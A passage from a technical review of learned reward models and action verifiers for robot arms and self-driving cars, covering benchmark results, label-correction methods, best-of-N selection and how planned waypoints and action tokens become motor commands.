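Liang and colleagues trained versions of Robometer with and without its main components. They tested these versions on LIBERO-90, a set of simulated tasks, and on new recordings made at three institutions in scenes not in the training data. Separation is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | τ, simulation | Separation, simulation | τ, new recordings | Separation, new recordings |
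|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and preferences, no failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress, preferences and failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

On the new recordings, preferences alone account for most of the improvement, even though the model had only wrong instructions and rewound videos to learn from. Failed attempts help less there than in the simulation. One likely reason is that the team made the simulated failures for both training and testing by adding random noise to the actions in successful demonstrations. The test failures therefore resembled the training failures more than a new robot's mistakes would, so the new recordings are better evidence of what failed attempts add.

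Removing one kind of pair at a time shows that rewinding matters most. τ on the new recordings drops from 0.64 to 0.48 without rewinding, to 0.56 without wrong instructions, and to 0.59 without the better-against-worse pairs. When Liang and colleagues replaced the joint comparison with the Bradley-Terry loss, τ fell to 0.33. The drop suggests that this network learns better by comparing two videos side by side, though it doesn't show that Bradley-Terry is a poor model of human choice.

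Robometer can't detect some failures because cameras don't record them. It has no direct information about contact forces or grip firmness, so it can miss a slipping object until the slip becomes visible. The team also didn't train it to recognise unsafe states.

### RoboReward's changed instructions and shortened videos

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models that watch a whole attempt and give it one score from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the task changed, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement missing, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement. They chose this scale after simulated tests in which policies learned faster from progress scores than from learned success-or-failure scores. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people can use them more consistently.

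Most of their videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot demonstrations, nearly all of them successful. They created failures by pairing a video with a different instruction, or by keeping the instruction and cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot earns partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" because the robot moved the pepper, but no credit for "clean the pot on the stove".

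GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans tasks that would deserve scores of 1 to 4. A smaller language model writes the new instructions for these tasks, and GPT-5 mini rejects inconsistent ones. This keeps the wrong instructions relevant to the scene, whereas Robometer uses an instruction from another recording. Lee and colleagues also added RoboArena, a collection of real attempts by robot policies with progress scores from human evaluators, for a total of 45,072 training examples.

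They tested 22 models, including two of their own, on 2,831 episodes. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, apart from their own. These are some of the mean absolute errors, where lower is better:

| Model | All episodes | RoboArena episodes |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before reward training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
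| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its accuracy because it helped create and check many of the labels. A person then reviewed every test example, but saw GPT-5 mini's reasoning and could only accept or discard the label. Discarding disputed examples probably also made the test easier than real use. The 1,000 RoboArena episodes are a fairer comparison because human evaluators set the scores. GPT-5 mini does slightly worse on those than Qwen3-VL 8B, which had no reward training.

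Training without synthetic failures raises RoboReward 4B's error on all episodes from 0.845 to 1.450 but barely changes its error on RoboArena (0.806 to 0.797). Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena, which uses a single type of robot, is too narrow to teach a general reward model. That is plausible, but most of the other test episodes are successes or synthetic failures made by the same process as those in the training data, so the results don't show how much synthetic failures help with natural failures on other robots.

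Accuracy also varies widely between robots and scenes, which averages don't show. RoboReward 8B, the best model overall, has an average error of 1.394 on a two-armed robot handling towels, more than twice its overall average.

The choice of measure can reverse the order of two models. RoboReward 8B has a clearly lower error than the 4B version on this benchmark, but it ranked attempts slightly worse in Liang and colleagues' tests, with a τ of 0.47 against 0.50. Robometer reached 0.64, or 0.55 when they trained it only on RoboReward's data. Part of its lead may come from its finer scale, because a model with five possible scores produces more ties, which this version of τ gives no credit for.

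### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a failure that gets a high score, and a false negative is a success that gets a low one. Lee and colleagues give examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for robotics:

- Told to pull a drawer out, the robot fails to grasp the handle and its arm drops to the right. The drawer stays closed, and the model gives 5 out of 5.
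- The robot pulls the drawer open, and the model gives 2 out of 5.
- Told to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel, the robot is still holding it above the towel in the last frame. The model gives 5 out of 5.

They then asked the model to describe the first video. It described the gripper closing around the handle and dragging the box, neither of which had happened. The mistake therefore came from misidentifying the events in the video, and a clearer scoring rule would probably not have fixed it.

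False positives and false negatives add equally to mean absolute error if they are the same distance from the truth, but they affect training differently. A false negative wastes a good example, while a false positive rewards the robot for failing and can make that failure more common. The 4B RoboReward model also produced false positives when Liang and colleagues used it to train a robot, frequently giving the top score for picking up the wrong object.

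### Preference labels from a language model

A language model can also replace the rater. In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare pairs of motions, without video, while a simulated robot was learning. For a four-legged robot, the model read a description of the desired behaviour and lists of numbers such as the body's speed, height and tilt and which feet were touching the ground. It then marked one motion as better, or marked the two as equal or impossible to compare. Labelling for a full training run cost about $2.50 to $3.

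They trained nine networks on these labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, kept the three with the lowest loss on held-out labels, and averaged their scores. For simple walking, each reward depended only on the current moment. For controlling how quickly the robot stepped, the network needed eight consecutive moments as input, because a single moment doesn't show rhythm.

Jian and colleagues assume that 15% of the labels are random, which limits the damage from any one bad label, just as the 10% assumption does for human labels. But this assumption only accounts for scattered mistakes. If a language model consistently labeled faster steps as better when the instruction was about stability, the reward model would learn that preference, and more labels would reinforce it.

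The standard for a good motion also changes during training. The prompt asks the language model to decide what matters most at each stage of learning, without listing the stages. For a walking robot, Jian and colleagues expect the priority to be standing up at first, then moving stably, then using the right gait. They retrain the reward model only on recent labels, and versions that used labels from the whole run failed to learn the requested gaits. A changing standard suits a robot that is still learning, but it means that scores from earlier and later versions of the reward model can't be compared.

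An AI rater's accuracy depends heavily on how much of each attempt it is shown. Liang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that asks a vision-language model to compare only the last frames of two attempts. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, RL-VLM-F picked the better attempt 55.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Robometer, which was given eight frames of each attempt. Some of RL-VLM-F's misses may have been cases where GPT-5 mini reported no difference.

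### When scores and comparisons disagree

An AI rater's scores can contradict its comparisons. For example, it may give one attempt at a drawer task a 4 and another a 3, then choose the second as better when comparing them directly. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini score and compare the same material, and found such reversals in 20.15% of the pairs. A reward model trained on both kinds of label then receives conflicting training signals.

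Their correction keeps the comparisons and changes the scores as little as possible. In their example, four attempts have scores of 2, 1, 5 and 3:

1. The comparisons put the attempts in the order 2, 4, 1, 3, from worst to best.
2. In that order, the scores are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The 3 and the 2 are the wrong way round.
3. The software replaces both with their average, giving 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 5.
4. It rounds to whole numbers, giving 1, 3, 3 and 5.

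The two attempts now tie, so the conflict disappears. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the comparisons are right, the corrected scores before rounding are at least as close to the true scores as the originals were. The rate of reversals after correction is 0%, but the method guarantees this even if the comparisons are wrong. The evidence for trusting comparisons is a separate check on 1,000 test examples, in which their 4B model's comparisons correlated at 0.55 with human judgements and its scores at only 0.42.

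Correcting the labels improves the trained model modestly. Its combined accuracy on scores and comparisons was 77.96 out of 100, compared with 77.09 for the model trained on uncorrected labels. Agreement between its scores and comparisons improved more, from 64.8% to 71.9%. The corrected version also had an extra stage of training, without which its accuracy was 76.59, slightly below the uncorrected version. So the correction seems mainly to make a reward model more consistent.

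### Does a more accurate score produce a better policy?

Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained with it. They measured this in Robomimic, a simulator for robot arms. They trained a vision-language model to predict the simulator's progress scores and saved checkpoints during training. They measured the mean absolute error of each checkpoint, and of the model before this training, on held-out episodes. They then used each one to fine-tune policies on three tasks and recorded how often the robot succeeded.

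A correlation of 0.83 is strong, and in a straight-line fit, accuracy would account for about 69% of the variation in success. But the experiment compared versions of one model, from untrained to fully trained, and a strong correlation is easier to find across such a wide range of quality. The result gives little reason to expect that a model with an error of 0.665 will train a better robot than one with an error of 0.691. Lee and colleagues compared only two reward models on a real arm, and the more accurate one produced better policies on both tasks.

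The held-out episodes are chosen before the policy starts to learn, so they may not resemble the motions it produces as it is trained to increase the reward model's score.

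## Turning a model's output into motor commands

A reward model scores a motion described by numbers, such as hand displacements or points on a road, most of which a motor cannot use directly. Software decodes the policy's output, converts it into control commands and passes these to a low-level controller, which keeps correcting the machine's motion. Each step can change the motion, so the machine's actual movement may differ from the one that scored highly.

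### Action tokens

Some VLA models produce actions the way a language model produces words, as a sequence of tokens from a fixed list. Suppose a policy divides hand displacements between −5 and +5 cm into 256 equal bins, numbered 0 to 255. Each bin is 10/256 = 0.039 cm wide, and the software uses the centre of the bin that the policy picked. Token 178 then decodes to

−5 + (178 + 0.5) × 10/256 = +1.97 cm.

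Rounding to a bin centre costs at most 0.02 cm, which rarely matters to a gripper.

Several motors must work together to move the hand by 1.97 cm. Inverse kinematics calculates joint angles that put the hand in its new position. For a small movement, the software solves Δx ≈ J(q)Δq for the joint changes Δq, where Δx is the hand's displacement and the matrix J depends on the arm's current posture q. A joint controller then repeatedly compares each joint's measured angle with its target and adjusts the motor to reduce the difference.

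If the arm is almost fully stretched, a 1.97 cm displacement may require a very large joint movement or be out of reach. A reward model that receives only the displacement, and not the arm's posture, cannot detect this.

Token policies can also be slow to start, because they usually generate all of a chunk's tokens before decoding it into actions. With one token per number, a chunk of 16 actions with eight numbers each takes 128 tokens, generated one after another. *NAT* (2026) puts the tokens in time order, so the robot can execute the early actions while the policy is still generating the later ones.

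### Action chunks from flow matching

Diffusion and flow-matching policies start from random noise and turn it into a whole chunk at once. In flow matching, a network predicts how to shift the numbers, and the software applies the shift in K small steps:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (1/K) v(xₖ, tₖ, C).

Here x₀ is the noise, v is the predicted shift, tₖ = k/K is the fraction of the process completed, and C contains the observation and the instruction. Each candidate starts from different noise.

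Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe the whole route on a real Franka arm:

1. The policy turns noise into a chunk of 16 actions in 10 steps. Each action has seven joint velocities and a gripper position.
2. A small verifier scores the first eight actions of two such chunks, and the software keeps the chunk with the higher score.
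3. The software clips each action to between −1 and 1, and rounds the gripper value to open or closed.
4. The arm executes the eight actions at 15 per second, which takes 0.53 seconds.
5. Two actions before the end, the software sends the policy a new observation and asks for the next chunk.

This arm needs no inverse kinematics because the policy outputs joint velocities directly. The verifier scores only the first eight actions of each 16-action chunk because the arm never executes the rest. If it scored all 16, a chunk could get the highest score because of movements the arm would never make.

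### Waypoints written as text

Driving models output waypoints more often than steering and pedal commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several reasons. Models can learn waypoints from recorded drives, and software can check the waypoints for collisions and score them. A steering or pedal command is harder to judge from a recording because its effect depends on the car's state and controller.

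FactorDrive, a model from *Factor Drive* (Huang, She and colleagues, 2026), writes its waypoints as text. It first writes out its reasoning and a one-sentence driving decision, then eight [x, y, heading] triplets, one for each half second from 0.5 to 4.0 seconds ahead. The origin is the centre of the car's rear axle, x is metres forward, y is metres to the left, and heading is in radians, with left turns positive. A plan to slow down on a straight road might begin [5.0, 0.0, 0.0], [9.75, 0.0, 0.0], [14.25, 0.0, 0.0].

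A program has to read this text before the car can use it, so during reinforcement learning Huang and colleagues give a format reward of 1 if the response has the required structure and eight parseable points, and 0 otherwise. The format reward has a weight of 0.2, and the reward for trajectory quality has a weight of 1.0. On NAVSIM, a driving benchmark built from recorded drives, the quality reward can reach 2, so formatting contributes at most 0.2 of a possible 2.2. Eight points that jumped 20 metres sideways would still get the full format reward, so the quality reward would have to penalise them.

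If a response has the wrong number of points or a missing bracket, the car gets no new plan. Depending on the fallback, it then keeps following its old plan or brakes for no visible reason. A parse failure in a verifier is harder to notice. When Hsieh and colleagues used GPT-5 and GPT-6 as verifiers, their software retried an invalid answer up to twice and then executed the first candidate action. The robot kept moving normally even though the verifier hadn't ranked that action.

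Many planners avoid parse failures by predicting coordinates with a fixed-size output layer. They always produce the right number of points, but a car may not be able to follow them.

### From waypoints to speed and steering

The first waypoint above is 5.0 metres from the car's current position, and the next two gaps are 4.75 and 4.5 metres. Dividing each gap by half a second gives speeds of 10, 9.5 and 9 m/s. The speed falls by 0.5 m/s every half second, so the car has to brake at 1 m/s².

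On a bend, the heading changes as well. If it changes by 0.05 radians in half a second, the yaw rate, or turning speed, is 0.1 rad/s. At 10 m/s, this produces a sideways acceleration of 10 × 0.1 = 1 m/s², equal in magnitude to the braking.

The kinematic bicycle model converts between such a path and the controls that produce it. It treats the car as a bicycle with a front wheel that steers and a rear wheel that doesn't, and assumes that neither slips. For position (x, y), heading θ, speed v, acceleration a, steering angle δ and distance L between the axles, the equations are

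dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = (v/L) tan δ, dv/dt = a.

Running the equations forwards turns controls into a path. The inverse calculation gets speed v, acceleration and yaw rate ω from the gaps between waypoints, as in the example above, and then finds the steering angle as δ = arctan(Lω/v), where L is the wheelbase. With a wheelbase of 2.9 metres, a yaw rate of 0.1 rad/s at 10 m/s needs a steering angle of 0.029 radians, or 1.7 degrees.

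That value of L comes from *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap* (Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues, 2026). To train policies that output throttle, steering and brake, they run the model forwards and compare the resulting waypoints with a recorded drive. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) uses the model in both directions to search over accelerations and yaw rates instead of waypoints, because randomly sampled positions give jagged paths that no car could drive.

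The bicycle model can still produce impossible motion. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues allow steering angles up to 0.6 radians, which gives a turning radius as small as 4.2 metres. At 10 m/s, that turn would need a sideways acceleration of 24 m/s², more than twice the acceleration of gravity, so a real car would slide.

The inverse also magnifies small errors in the waypoints. If the second waypoint in the example moves forward by 10 cm, the speeds become 10, 9.7 and 8.8 m/s, and the steady braking of 1 m/s² becomes 0.6 and then 1.8 m/s². If the waypoints were a tenth of a second apart, the same shift would change one of the accelerations by 20 m/s².

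A car's controller may use much less of the plan than the reward model scored. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) describes a standard controller for CARLA, a driving simulator. The controller averages the gaps between waypoints to get one desired speed, and steers towards a waypoint about 4 metres ahead. Two PID controllers, which respond to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, set the steering and throttle. The car brakes if the desired speed is below 0.4 m/s or if its actual speed is more than 1.1 times the desired speed.

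For the example plan, this controller would calculate an average speed of 9.5 m/s. At 10 m/s, the car is only 1.05 times as fast, so the brake stays off. The controller also suppresses the throttle above 5 m/s, so the car coasts. If a reward model gave a high score to a plan to brake steadily at 1 m/s², that score would be for a motion the car doesn't make.

### Plans that a car cannot follow

Planners often produce motion that exceeds a car's limits. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) checked plans against a simulator's limits on acceleration, yaw rate, yaw acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. VaVAM, a flow-matching planner, broke at least one limit at 44% of its waypoints. UniAD, an older planner that predicts a single path, broke at least one at 16%. Most violations were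 in the middle of the plan.

Zhang and colleagues' repair keeps the last waypoint and the car's recent path fixed and smooths the points between them. This changed the plans' average distance from the human drive by only 3 cm, but on 34 simulated scenes, the driving score, out of 100, rose from 23.1 to 39.6 for VaVAM and from 27.8 to 37.3 for UniAD. They also replayed the controller on 1,500 pairs of original and smoothed plans. The steering was turning at its maximum rate in 20.1% of steps with the original plans and 12.9% with the smoothed ones.

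The driving score includes comfort, which smoothing improves directly, but VaVAM's score also rose from 11.0 to 24.5 in a second simulator that doesn't score comfort, even though the car left the road slightly more often there. The benefit was smaller for planners whose plans already met most of the limits. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues found little benefit from smoothing plans by passing them through the bicycle model. On a harder version of NAVSIM, one planner's score rose from 34.7 to 35.0 and another's fell from 40.9 to 38.8. Smoothing therefore probably helps most when the original plans are very jagged.

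This is a problem for any score based mainly on position. Waymo's rater feedback score accepts errors of half a metre or more, so it would probably give a jagged plan and its smoothed version nearly the same score, even if the car drove much better with one of them. Closeness to a human drive can also be misleading. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, VaVAM's plans were typically 1.2 metres from the human path in episodes that ended in a collision, but 2.0 metres away in episodes the car completed.

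### The same plan under different controllers

Even a feasible plan leads to different motion under different controllers. The gap between the planned and actual position is called the tracking error. If a car is moving at 10 m/s and its steering responds 0.2 seconds late, it travels 2 metres before the wheels start to turn. This delay may be harmless on a wide bend but cause a collision next to a parked car, so it can change which candidate trajectory is best.

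In *Plans Are Not Executions*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested WoTE, a planner that scores 256 candidate trajectories by forecasting what would happen after each. They simulated ten controllers that differed in how they accelerated and steered. Predicting how the controller would execute each candidate, and scoring that path instead of the planned one, raised WoTE's average NAVSIM score only from 87.98 to 88.02 out of 100.

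Their explanation is that WoTE's forecasting network was trained on planned trajectories, so it already allows for some difference between the plan and the car's motion. If the input path already includes the controller's delay, the network still adds its usual allowance, so the delay is counted twice.

Zhao and colleagues got better results by keeping the original plan as the input and adjusting the forecast. Their method learns how a controller executes plans from examples of planned and executed trajectories, and it raised the average score by 0.61 points. On scenes where WoTE had originally scored below 80, the average rose from 32.0 to 46.1. These scenes were chosen for their low scores, so almost any change was likely to help. An adjustment with no information about the controller raised the average to 35.2, so the further rise to 46.1 is better evidence that accounting for the controller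 helps.

A rule-based score can be applied directly to the executed path because it contains no learned assumptions about the controller. Zhang and colleagues give the example of PDM-Closed, a planner that simulates each proposal with a vehicle model and a tracking controller before choosing one.

### Delay, re-planning and jerks between chunks

A model plans from the scene as it was when the cameras recorded it. FactorDrive takes an average of 3.46 seconds to produce a four-second plan on an H100 graphics processor. In that time, a car moving at 10 m/s would travel about 35 metres, and only the last half second of the plan would remain. NAVSIM executes the plan as if it had been ready immediately, so FactorDrive's score of 91.0 does not include the effect of this delay. Huang and colleagues suggest that lower-precision arithmetic could make the model faster.

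Scoring takes time too. In Hsieh and colleagues' simulations, a typical query took 0.72 seconds with their small verifier and 7.4 seconds with GPT-6, including the simulator's own time. At 15 actions per second, an arm using GPT-6 would either stand still during the query or execute 111 actions before it finished.

If an arm waits for each new chunk, the policy must respond within one control step (67 milliseconds at 15 Hz) to avoid pauses. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls this practically unattainable. The arm can instead keep executing the old chunk while the policy prepares the next one. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) points out that the robot or its surroundings may then change before the new chunk starts. For example, if someone has moved a cup, the gripper closes where the cup used to be.

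Longer chunks mean fewer pauses but make the robot slower to react. They may also be less accurate. In *When to Switch* (2026), prediction errors rose sharply at transitions between parts of a task, and these peaks were higher with longer chunks. Shorter chunks let the robot respond sooner, but according to *FutureRTC* (2026), they often cause jerky motion between chunks.

The jerks can occur even when both chunks are good. Suppose one chunk starts moving the hand around the left side of a cup, and the next follows part of a path around the right side. Either path would work, but switching between them makes the hand jump sideways, perhaps into the cup. A reward model that scores each chunk separately can make such switches more likely, because a tiny difference in score may favour the left at one query and the right at the next.

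Real-time chunking addresses this by giving the policy the actions the robot has already committed to and having it generate a chunk that continues them. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulates the delay during training so that the policy learns to continue the committed actions itself. On real robots that built boxes and made espresso, this version matched the earlier method's speed and task performance with less computation.

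A car can react between plans if its controller runs faster than its planner. In simulated drives, Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, ran their policy once every 25 control steps at 10 Hz, so the car followed each plan for 2.5 seconds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Planning*, trained a separate network to issue commands at 20 Hz. The network runs in 3.8 milliseconds, reuses the latest processed camera and lidar data, and receives the car's current speed and yaw rate at every step. They trained it through a model of the car that included delays and limits in the steering, throttle and brakes. Compared with a leading earlier system, it nearly halved the average jerk in simulation and reduced brake switching by 64%.

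### Wrong units, wrong frames and saturation

Some failures come from simple mistakes in the conversion:

| Mistake | Effect on the numbers | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding token 178 over −10 to +10 cm | +3.95 cm instead of +1.97 cm | Every hand movement is twice as long as intended |
| Treating half-second waypoints as tenth-second waypoints | 47.5 m/s instead of 9.5 m/s | The car accelerates as hard as its controller allows |
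| Reading radians as degrees | A turn of 0.1 degrees instead of 5.7 | The car hardly turns |
| Confusing left-handed and right-handed coordinates | Left and right change places | The car drives normally on a straight road but turns the wrong way at a junction |

*Bench2Drive-Plan* has to handle the last of these because its planners use right-handed coordinates and CARLA uses left-handed ones. These mistakes happen after the policy produces its output, so a reward model that scores that output would give the same score with or without them. Only a reward model that scores the recorded motion could detect them.

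Saturation happens when a command exceeds what the machine can do or what its software allows. Suppose a policy outputs velocities of 1.4 and 0.7 for two joints, and the software clips values to 1. The first joint was supposed to turn twice as fast as the second but now turns only about 1.4 times as fast, so the hand moves in a different direction as well as more slowly. An arm with this problem typically makes slow movements accurately but veers off course on fast ones. A car whose steering saturates runs wide on sharp bends.

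Scaling both velocities by the same factor would preserve the direction, but the hand would still arrive late. If the reward model scores the velocities before clipping, the score applies to a movement that is faster than the arm's actual movement and in a different direction. Safety filters that alter commands can create the same mismatch.

### Moving to another vehicle or arm

The same command has different effects on different machines. A steering angle of 0.029 radians at 10 m/s turns the car in the earlier example at 0.1 rad/s. It would turn a van with 3.5 metres between its axles at 0.083 rad/s, so the van would run wide on every bend. Waypoints transfer better because the van's own controller can calculate the steering angle. But with the same steering limit of 0.6 radians, the van's tightest turn has a radius of 5.1 metres, compared with 4.2 metres for the car, so the van may be unable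 to follow a plan that suited the car.

Seo and Joa tested a transfer of this kind with Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model trained on a different vehicle and camera arrangement from Waymo's. They used fixed rules to convert Waymo's images into the model's expected format and to adapt its plans to the Waymo vehicle. With their method for adjusting the influence of the model's written reasoning, the model got a rater feedback score of 8.135 on Waymo's hidden test set, compared with 8.079 for the best published system. This is good evidence that the converted plans resemble ones that raters liked, but the score is open-loop, so it doesn't show how accurately a Waymo car would follow them.

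Recordings from the new machine can help close this gap. In tests on five simulated controllers, Zhao and colleagues' method worked as well with 64 pairs of planned and executed trajectories as with 1,024.

Robot arms can differ even more than cars. A command of seven joint velocities can't be applied directly to an arm with six joints, and the same velocities move the hand differently if the links have other lengths. Hand displacements transfer more easily because inverse kinematics can recalculate the joint angles, but the new arm may not reach as far. A verifier that scores joint velocities, like Hsieh and colleagues', would need examples from the new arm, even if a reward model that scores video could still recognise a successful attempt.

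## Choosing among candidate actions for a robot arm

A policy that starts from random noise, or picks its action tokens at random, produces a slightly different motion each time it runs. Best-of-N selection uses this variation by ranking N motions sampled from a policy with frozen weights.

### The procedure and the most it can achieve

At each query, the software samples N action chunks from the policy, each starting from fresh noise. A verifier f(s, a) then scores each chunk a in the current situation s. The arm executes the highest-scoring chunk, or the first part of it, before the next query.

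The verifier chooses many times in one attempt, so even a slight advantage at each choice can add up. In the real-robot tests by Hsieh and colleagues, an attempt lasts up to 600 control steps and each choice covers eight of them, so the verifier chooses up to 75 times.

Selection helps only if some candidates would succeed where others fail. *PlanDiv* (2026) reports that candidates from a VLA model differed in only 18% of their tokens. A single candidate succeeded from 76% of starting states, and a perfect verifier choosing among eight would have raised that to 86%. In the other 14% of states, all eight failed. If each candidate had failed independently 24% of the time, at least one of the eight would have succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases.

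### How far selection moves the robot from its policy

Larger values of N take more time and move the robot further from its original behaviour. KL divergence measures that second cost, and for best-of-N it has a simple formula. Rank every motion the policy might produce by its score, and let u be the fraction of them that a given motion beats. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, its probability density is N uᴺ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence of the second distribution from the first is

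∫₀¹ N uᴺ⁻¹ ln(N uᴺ⁻¹) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives 0.19 nats for N = 2, 0.64 for N = 4, 1.20 for N = 8 and 1.84 for N = 16. (A nat is a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits.)

The formula holds if the candidates are independent samples from the policy, the verifier always gives the same motion the same score, and no two motions tie. With ties or repeated motions, it overstates the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with the exact divergence for finite sets of outputs, which levels off as N grows. With ten equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed ln 10 = 2.30 nats, but the formula gives 3.17 at N = 64. A flow-matching policy almost never produces the same motion twice, but a policy that outputs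 tokens may often repeat one.

The formula also gives the divergence for only one query. Divergences accumulate over an attempt, so choosing among 16 candidates 75 times adds up to about 138 nats.

The formula for KL divergence gives the same value for an excellent verifier and a terrible one, so it doesn't measure whether the robot has improved. A related limit is more useful for safety. At any one query, selection can make a motion at most N times as likely. If the policy reaches for the wrong drawer in one sample out of 1,000, the best of 16 will do so at most 1.6% of the time, however badly the verifier scores. Searching beyond the candidates or fine-tuning the policy has no built-in limit like this.

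### Learning from distance to a demonstrated action

A verifier needs training labels for single actions, and these are easiest to get from recorded demonstrations. In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) started with more than 40,000 recorded trajectories of a WidowX arm. At each recorded moment, they sampled actions from a policy, grouped similar ones and compared the groups' representatives in pairs. In each pair, they labeled the action closer to the demonstrated one as better. They measured closeness by root mean square error (RMSE) over seven numbers that describe the hand's movement, its rotation and the gripper.

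This produced 20 million comparisons without human labelling, enough to train a verifier with seven billion parameters. On the real arm, the software samples five actions from OpenVLA, an open VLA model, and fits a Gaussian distribution to the movements. It then draws 16 new actions from that distribution and sets the gripper by majority vote. This is faster than running the policy 16 times, but the KL formula no longer applies because the candidates don't come directly from the policy.

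In simulation, the method raised OpenVLA's average success by 9 points to 47.5%. Kwok and colleagues varied the number of candidates and reported the best result for each task, which probably inflates the gain. *VeriSpace* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller rise, from 37.0% to 40.5%, in a later test on the same four tasks with eight candidates.

Distance from the demonstrated action can be a poor measure of an action's quality. Suppose a demonstrator moved the hand 5 cm to the left to avoid a cup. Moving 5 cm to the right would work equally well, but that is 10 cm from the demonstrated action, while going straight into the cup is only 5 cm from it. A label based on distance therefore ranks the collision above the safe movement to the right. It also penalizes a 1 cm error in open space as much as a 1 cm error at a drawer handle, where precision matters more.

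Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RoVer*, call their verifier a process reward model because it scores each step, not just the finished attempt. Its labels are again distances to the demonstrated action, which they acknowledge as a limitation. RoVer adds a prediction of which direction to move an action to improve it. During training, the software adds noise to a demonstrated action, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noisy version back to the original. When the robot runs, the software creates extra candidates along the predicted direction and scores them together with the policy's own.

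Tests of this method used CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot attempts five instructions in a row. The average number completed rose from 3.19 to 3.33 for one policy, 3.61 to 3.84 for another and 4.01 to 4.12 for a third. With equal numbers of candidates, following the predicted direction worked better than adding random noise for the first two policies. The results were less consistent for the third, which outputs actions in chunks, because the verifier scored only the first action of each chunk. The predicted direction can also reproduce the label's error. If a candidate passes to the right of the cup and the demonstration went left, the predicted direction points into the cup.

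VeriSpace adds depth information and written reasoning. Given an instruction to put a blue cube on a plate, it describes where the cube, the plate and the gripper are, how they should be arranged at the end, and how the gripper should move to get there. It then gives a score. This should help with small differences in height or clearance that are hard to judge from a flat image. Removing the depth input lowered OpenVLA's success rate in simulation from 55.0% to 42.0%, and removing the reasoning lowered it to 48.5%.

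VeriSpace's preference labels are still based on distance to a demonstrated action. Other AI models produced the depth maps, object locations and descriptions for its reasoning examples, so it can also learn their mistakes. VeriSpace also helped a stronger policy much less on the same simulated tasks. It raised OpenVLA's success rate from 37.0% to 55.0%, but π0-FAST's only from 57.0% to 60.5%. On cube stacking, each policy succeeded 28% of the time without VeriSpace. With it, OpenVLA reached 62% and π0-FAST stayed at 28%.

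### DIVER: learning from success and failure

The outcome of a whole attempt is a fairer label in the cup example, because a successful path on the right counts as much as one on the left. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) let a frozen policy attempt tasks, recorded which attempts succeeded, and trained a small network f to distinguish actions in successful attempts from those in failed ones.

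Let ρ⁺(s, a) be the frequency of action a in situation s among successful attempts, and ρ⁻(s, a) the frequency among failures. If the network trains on equal amounts of both, its ideal output is f = ρ⁺/(ρ⁺ + ρ⁻). The verifier's score is the logarithm of the odds,

ln(f / (1 − f)) = ln(ρ⁺ / ρ⁻).

An action that is three times as common in successes as in failures has f = 0.75 and a score of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. An action that is equally common in both scores 0.

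This ratio depends partly on the situation. When the gripper is already holding a cup above the right plate, almost any action scores well. Ideally, this doesn't affect the choice, because all the candidates at one query share the same situation, which adds the same amount to each score.

More seriously, every action in an attempt gets the same label. A perfect reach for a drawer handle is labeled a failure if the arm then loses its grip, and a clumsy reach is labeled a success if the robot later corrects it and completes the task. These errors tend to average out over many attempts, but Park and colleagues had only 160 on the real robot. Much of each attempt is also uninformative, because successes and failures look alike while the hand crosses empty space.

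DIVER therefore gives more weight to moments when the policy's candidates differ:

1. At each recorded moment, the software samples 32 chunks from the policy and takes the policy's internal representation of each, a list of numbers from its final layer.
2. It calculates the variance of each number across the 32 chunks and averages these variances.
3. It expresses the result as z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that attempt.
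4. It multiplies the training loss at that moment by exp(0.5z), limited to between 0.4 and 2.5.

A moment one standard deviation above the average counts 1.65 times as much as an average one, and a moment one standard deviation below counts 0.61 times as much. The high weights tend to fall just before the robot grasps or places something.

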